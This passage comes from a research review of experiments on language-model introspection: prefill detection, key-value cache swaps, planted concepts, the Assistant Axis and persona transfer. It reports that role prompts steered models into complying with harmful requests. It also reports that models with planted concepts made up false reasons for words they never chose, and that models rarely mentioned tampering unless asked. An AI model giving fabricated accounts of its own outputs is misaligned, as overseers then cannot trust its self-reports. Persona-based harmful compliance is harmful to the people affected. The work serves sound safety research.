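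Receipts with no error could help distinguish these explanations. Carelessness should make the model flag fewer totals of any kind, while general uncertainty could also make it flag more correct ones. Another control is an equally improbable statement unrelated to the work, such as "I am a left-handed assistant". All of this is inferred from the entropy results, which don't show that the effect would last through a menu translation, or that uncertainty about the next token becomes uncertainty about whether to flag a total.

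### How a model reports a prefill

G. and Lindsey found that whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reported a prefill depended on something other than how surprising the inserted text was.

The experimenters told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and after it had answered, they asked it whether this had happened. They then intervened in its key-value cache. As a model processes each token, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model uses the key to determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and the value to pass information to them. The cache stores both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

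In five subjects, the model reported short prefills such as "Haggis is" with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the cached entries for the user's request to think of a food with entries from the request to describe haggis. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the other. They also tried the reverse, letting the model choose its own topic and then swapping in entries from a request about a different topic. In all eight subjects, this made the model report a prefill that had not happened, for at least some timings of the swap.

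The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before the model began to analyse that answer. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the earlier entries only when it has to give a verdict. The verdict didn't change when the researchers kept only the part of the swap's effect that lay along the patterns for entropy and surprise, but the rest of the effect was enough to change it completely.

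G. and Lindsey interpret the cached entries as a record of what the model intended to write. But swapping them also changes, in effect, which question the model treats its answer as responding to. An answer about pizza looks odd after a request to describe haggis, even if the model never intended anything. The experiment clearly shows that the verdict depends on the earlier message, but it is weaker evidence that the verdict depends on an intention.

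The models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly ever mentioned tampering unless asked, which would fit a comparison made only on request. A model could therefore process "I am a careless assistant" and reach the receipts without making the comparison. Its predictions could still become less certain, because that response to surprise doesn't depend on being asked a question.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

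In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested the idea of a stored intention more directly. Claude models read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had said it on purpose or by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation with a change to the model's internal activity. He had recorded this activity when the model was about to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern specific to bread. He added this pattern while the model processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often described the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. In one case, it began to explain the word, called its own explanation bizarre and backed away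 from it. The made-up reasons resemble the explanations that people in the choice blindness studies gave for choices they had not made.

The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer disowned the word. One control planted a random other concept, because any disturbance might change a model's answer. A second control planted the right concept only after the word, during the question about whether it was an accident. This didn't have a similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the word.

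Of nine Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest fall in disavowals, and many of the others showed a smaller one. Lindsey presents these results for the inserted word as graphs. The figure of about 20% that researchers often quote from this work comes from a different test, in which Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had to notice and name a planted concept with no prefilled word. In Opus 4.1, the effect of the inserted word was strongest slightly over halfway through the network, while planted concepts were easiest to notice about two-thirds of the way through, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

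The result shows that a model's answer about whether it meant a word can depend on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text. It doesn't show that this activity was an intention. Planting "bread" may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so the word looked like a reasonable reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but a model can do that and still associate the sentence with bread.

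Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, criticize the related claim that models can identify planted concepts. They repeated the test without a prefilled word on Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of the planted concepts and Llama up to 31.7%, with no false alarms in 80 trials. But Qwen correctly named at most 13.9% of the concepts, and Llama at most 12.9%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time.

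The two models could apparently detect that something was unusual but not identify it. The detection rates may also be inflated by a tendency to agree. With one setting that raised detection, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% of trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still found more detection than this tendency could explain, but only at some layers.

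One of their experiments did use a prefill, replacing the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept, for example "Bread". When they planted nothing, the word never led the models to report a planted thought. When they planted the concept, the word raised Qwen's rate of naming it by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of detection by up to 11.4. The models seem to have used the text to identify the concept, and relied more on their internal activity to detect that something was wrong.

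This criticism doesn't apply directly to Lindsey's inserted-word test, which Lederman and Mahowald did not repeat. In that test, a matching concept made Opus 4.1 accept the word and a random one did not, so general sensitivity to disturbance can't explain the result. But the matching concept could still have worked by making the word more plausible. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a broader version of this doubt, which is whether accurate detection shows that a model represents its own states or only that it responds to an irregularity and reports it.

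None of these models was given a task after claiming or disowning the word. A follow-up could prefill "I am a careless assistant", plant the concept of carelessness beforehand in half of the trials, and compare the receipts. Planting the concept would also directly steer the model towards carelessness, so the researchers would need a third group of trials with the planted concept but no prefilled statement.

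### The default Assistant as a reference

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion paper to *From Simulation to Enaction*, examines what a model compares a text with when it judges who wrote it. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, from librarian to pirate. It then judged the summaries as the default Assistant and under each persona, answering "Me" or "Someone else".

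The default Assistant claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries as its own and 5% of the pirate's. Its claim rate fell as a persona's internal activity moved further from the Assistant's ($r = -0.88$). It also fell as the entropy gap grew ($r = -0.81$). The entropy gap is the Assistant's entropy on a persona's text minus that persona's entropy on the same text. The correlation between distance and entropy gap was 0.66.

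The model almost never claimed famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence as its own, even though it processed them with very low entropy. Low entropy alone was therefore not enough for it to claim a text.

When the judge was an unusual persona, such as a dragon, how far its entropy fell below the *Assistant's* on the same text was the better predictor of whether it claimed the text as its own. Comparing its entropy with the actual writer's did not predict its claims. A dragon tended to claim text that suited a dragon better than it suited an assistant. Claims between two unusual personas could be one-sided. The pirate claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, while the dragon claimed only 30% of the pirate's.

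G. then replaced the Assistant in this calculation with each of the 22 personas. The Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most unusual judges, but it ranked between 15th and 22nd of 23 for judges close to it. The default Assistant therefore seems to be a useful reference mainly when a model plays a very different character.

G. suggests, in what he calls speculation, that the model may be weighing whether its current persona or the Assistant wrote the text. He argues partly that every persona is a shift away from the Assistant, so the model can always return by undoing the shift. But researchers chose to measure personas from the Assistant, and they could just as well have measured them from the librarian. The 22 substitutes are better evidence, although they come from one model and very short texts.

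Another result bears more directly on self-conditioning. Llama was asked a question about looking at the stars and answered it in three roles: a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then fed each answer back to the model, word by word, under an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt. The model's average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times higher than under the matching role prompt, but the gap had narrowed considerably by token 80. The simulator idea predicts this narrowing, since each word adds evidence about which character is speaking. The result also suggests that dozens of words in a strong voice shift a model's expectations much more than a short sentence such as "I am a careless assistant" would.

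### The Assistant Axis and the latest message

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a way to measure how close a model is to its default character at every turn of a conversation. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 240 questions in up to 275 roles, averaged the model's internal activity for each role, and did the same for the default Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the Assistant's average and the average of the roles. The model's closeness to its default character in a given reply is measured by the reply's position on this axis.

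Changing a model's position on the axis changes what the model does. The researchers gave Qwen and Llama prompts that told them to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. Preventing the models' activity from moving too far from the Assistant end cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of ability. By contrast, steering experiments by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues changed models' self-reports but not their risk-taking.

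Position on the axis also affects self-description. Lu and colleagues had two base models complete the prefilled openings "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant end, the models more often described helpful occupations such as therapist or consultant, and Gemma mentioned fewer traits such as anxious or impatient. An insertion experiment would have to do the reverse, writing the self-description first and then measuring how far the model moved along the axis.

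When the researchers analysed traits in the same way as roles, "conscientious" and "methodical" were at the Assistant end of the main dimension and "flippant" was at the other. "I am careful" may therefore describe roughly where a model already is on that dimension, which is another reason to expect "I am careless" to move it more.

Lu and colleagues next examined long conversations on four topics, with another model playing the user. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when it was emotional problems or the nature of AI. To find out why, they converted 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of meaning, and used these to predict the model's position in its next reply.

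The latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position (measured by $R^2$), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest user message and not on where the model was before.

If these findings are right, a self-description several turns back has limited influence on its own. Any history unrelated to the latest message can account for at most the remaining 23% to 47% of the variation, and some of that is noise. The figures are also evidence against the idea that each kind of message moves a model a predictable distance from its previous position.

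However, opposite explanations could produce the same two figures. Suppose a model's position depends only on the latest message. Consecutive messages in a conversation tend to be similar, so the model would move little between replies, and the message would predict its position well and its movement poorly. Now suppose a model tends to stay where its own last reply left it. A user who has just received a mystical reply is likely to ask a mystical question, so the latest message would reflect where the model already was and would again predict position well and movement poorly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that user messages depend on the conversation so far.

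$R^2$ also describes only the variation in these conversations, where nobody inserted an unusual statement. A direct test would replay identical user messages, as Li and colleagues did, and change only the self-description in an earlier assistant turn. Any difference in the model's later position would then have to come from the assistant's side of the conversation.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position during one reply predicts its conduct in the next. They had models answer a harmless question in one of 275 roles, then respond to a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the role prompt could have caused both, so this doesn't show that the first reply influenced the second. Angels and demons were also about equally far from the Assistant, yet demons gave more harmful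 replies, so distance doesn't fully explain the harmful replies.

### What the cache carries between turns

Changing the cache tests more directly whether an earlier reply affects a later one. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which the model gradually comes to claim that it is conscious.

The first experiment measured the model's position on the Assistant Axis while it processed the user's messages. In one version, the model was kept close to the Assistant during its own replies, and in the other it was allowed to drift. Its position during user messages was nearly identical in both versions, so the model did not seem to maintain its persona while processing them.

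The second experiment tested whether the model's cached replies could bring the persona back. Without changing any text, Beckmann and Butlin shifted the cached entries for the assistant's earlier words towards the Assistant end of the axis. They then asked "who are you?" ten times with each version of the cache. The model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original cache and a "language model" with the edited one. On 12 other questions, a judge model scored how strongly the answers expressed the conscious persona, from 0 to 9. The average fell from 5.5 with the original cache to 2.1 with the edited one.

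This shows that cached information from earlier assistant turns can affect how a model later describes itself, even when a user message comes in between. It is compatible with the finding by Lu and colleagues, since a model could rebuild its persona at each reply from both the latest message and its own earlier words. The main uncertainty is whether the assistant's words have a special role. The same edit anywhere in the cache might steer the next answer, so the important comparison is an equally large edit to the cached information for the user's words. Beckmann and Butlin call their results preliminary, and they measured only the model's answers to questions, not its behavior on a separate task.

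The model computes keys and values for the whole conversation it receives, so a fabricated past turn gets cached entries too. Beckmann and Butlin explain that rebuilding a cache from the same text with the same model reproduces the original entries, apart from small numerical errors. If an inserted "I am careless" has less influence than a sentence the model generated, the reason has to be that it fits its context poorly.

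In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play a terse nurse while they replaced its cached entries with those from a run in which it played Priya, an anxious graduate of a coding bootcamp. They then counted typical Priya phrases, such as "um" and "oh no", in ten short replies for each setting.

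Replacing entries in the middle layers, 9 to 20, produced 15.5 such phrases per 100 words and kept the text varied. Replacing entries in all layers produced 24.8, but the replies became more repetitive. Replacing entries in only the early layers had essentially no effect on the wording, although the entries in those layers closely matched Priya's. A close internal match to a persona therefore doesn't show that the model will behave like that persona.

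These entries came from a run in which the model had already written as Priya, so they may have reflected her wording as well as her character. The researchers therefore repeated the transfer after running both personas on identical text, with only the system prompts differing. The model's internal activity still shifted towards Priya. The cache can therefore hold information about a persona beyond the words themselves, at least for this one pair of very different characters.

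The same technique could show how an inserted self-description affects the way the model checks receipts. A researcher could let a model translate the menu after "I am a careful assistant", then replace only the cached entries for that statement with those for "I am a careless assistant". If the model then flagged fewer wrong totals, it would be drawing on the statement directly. If the swap changed nothing, but the model flagged fewer in a full run with the careless statement, the effect must have passed through the translation or through other entries computed after the statement.
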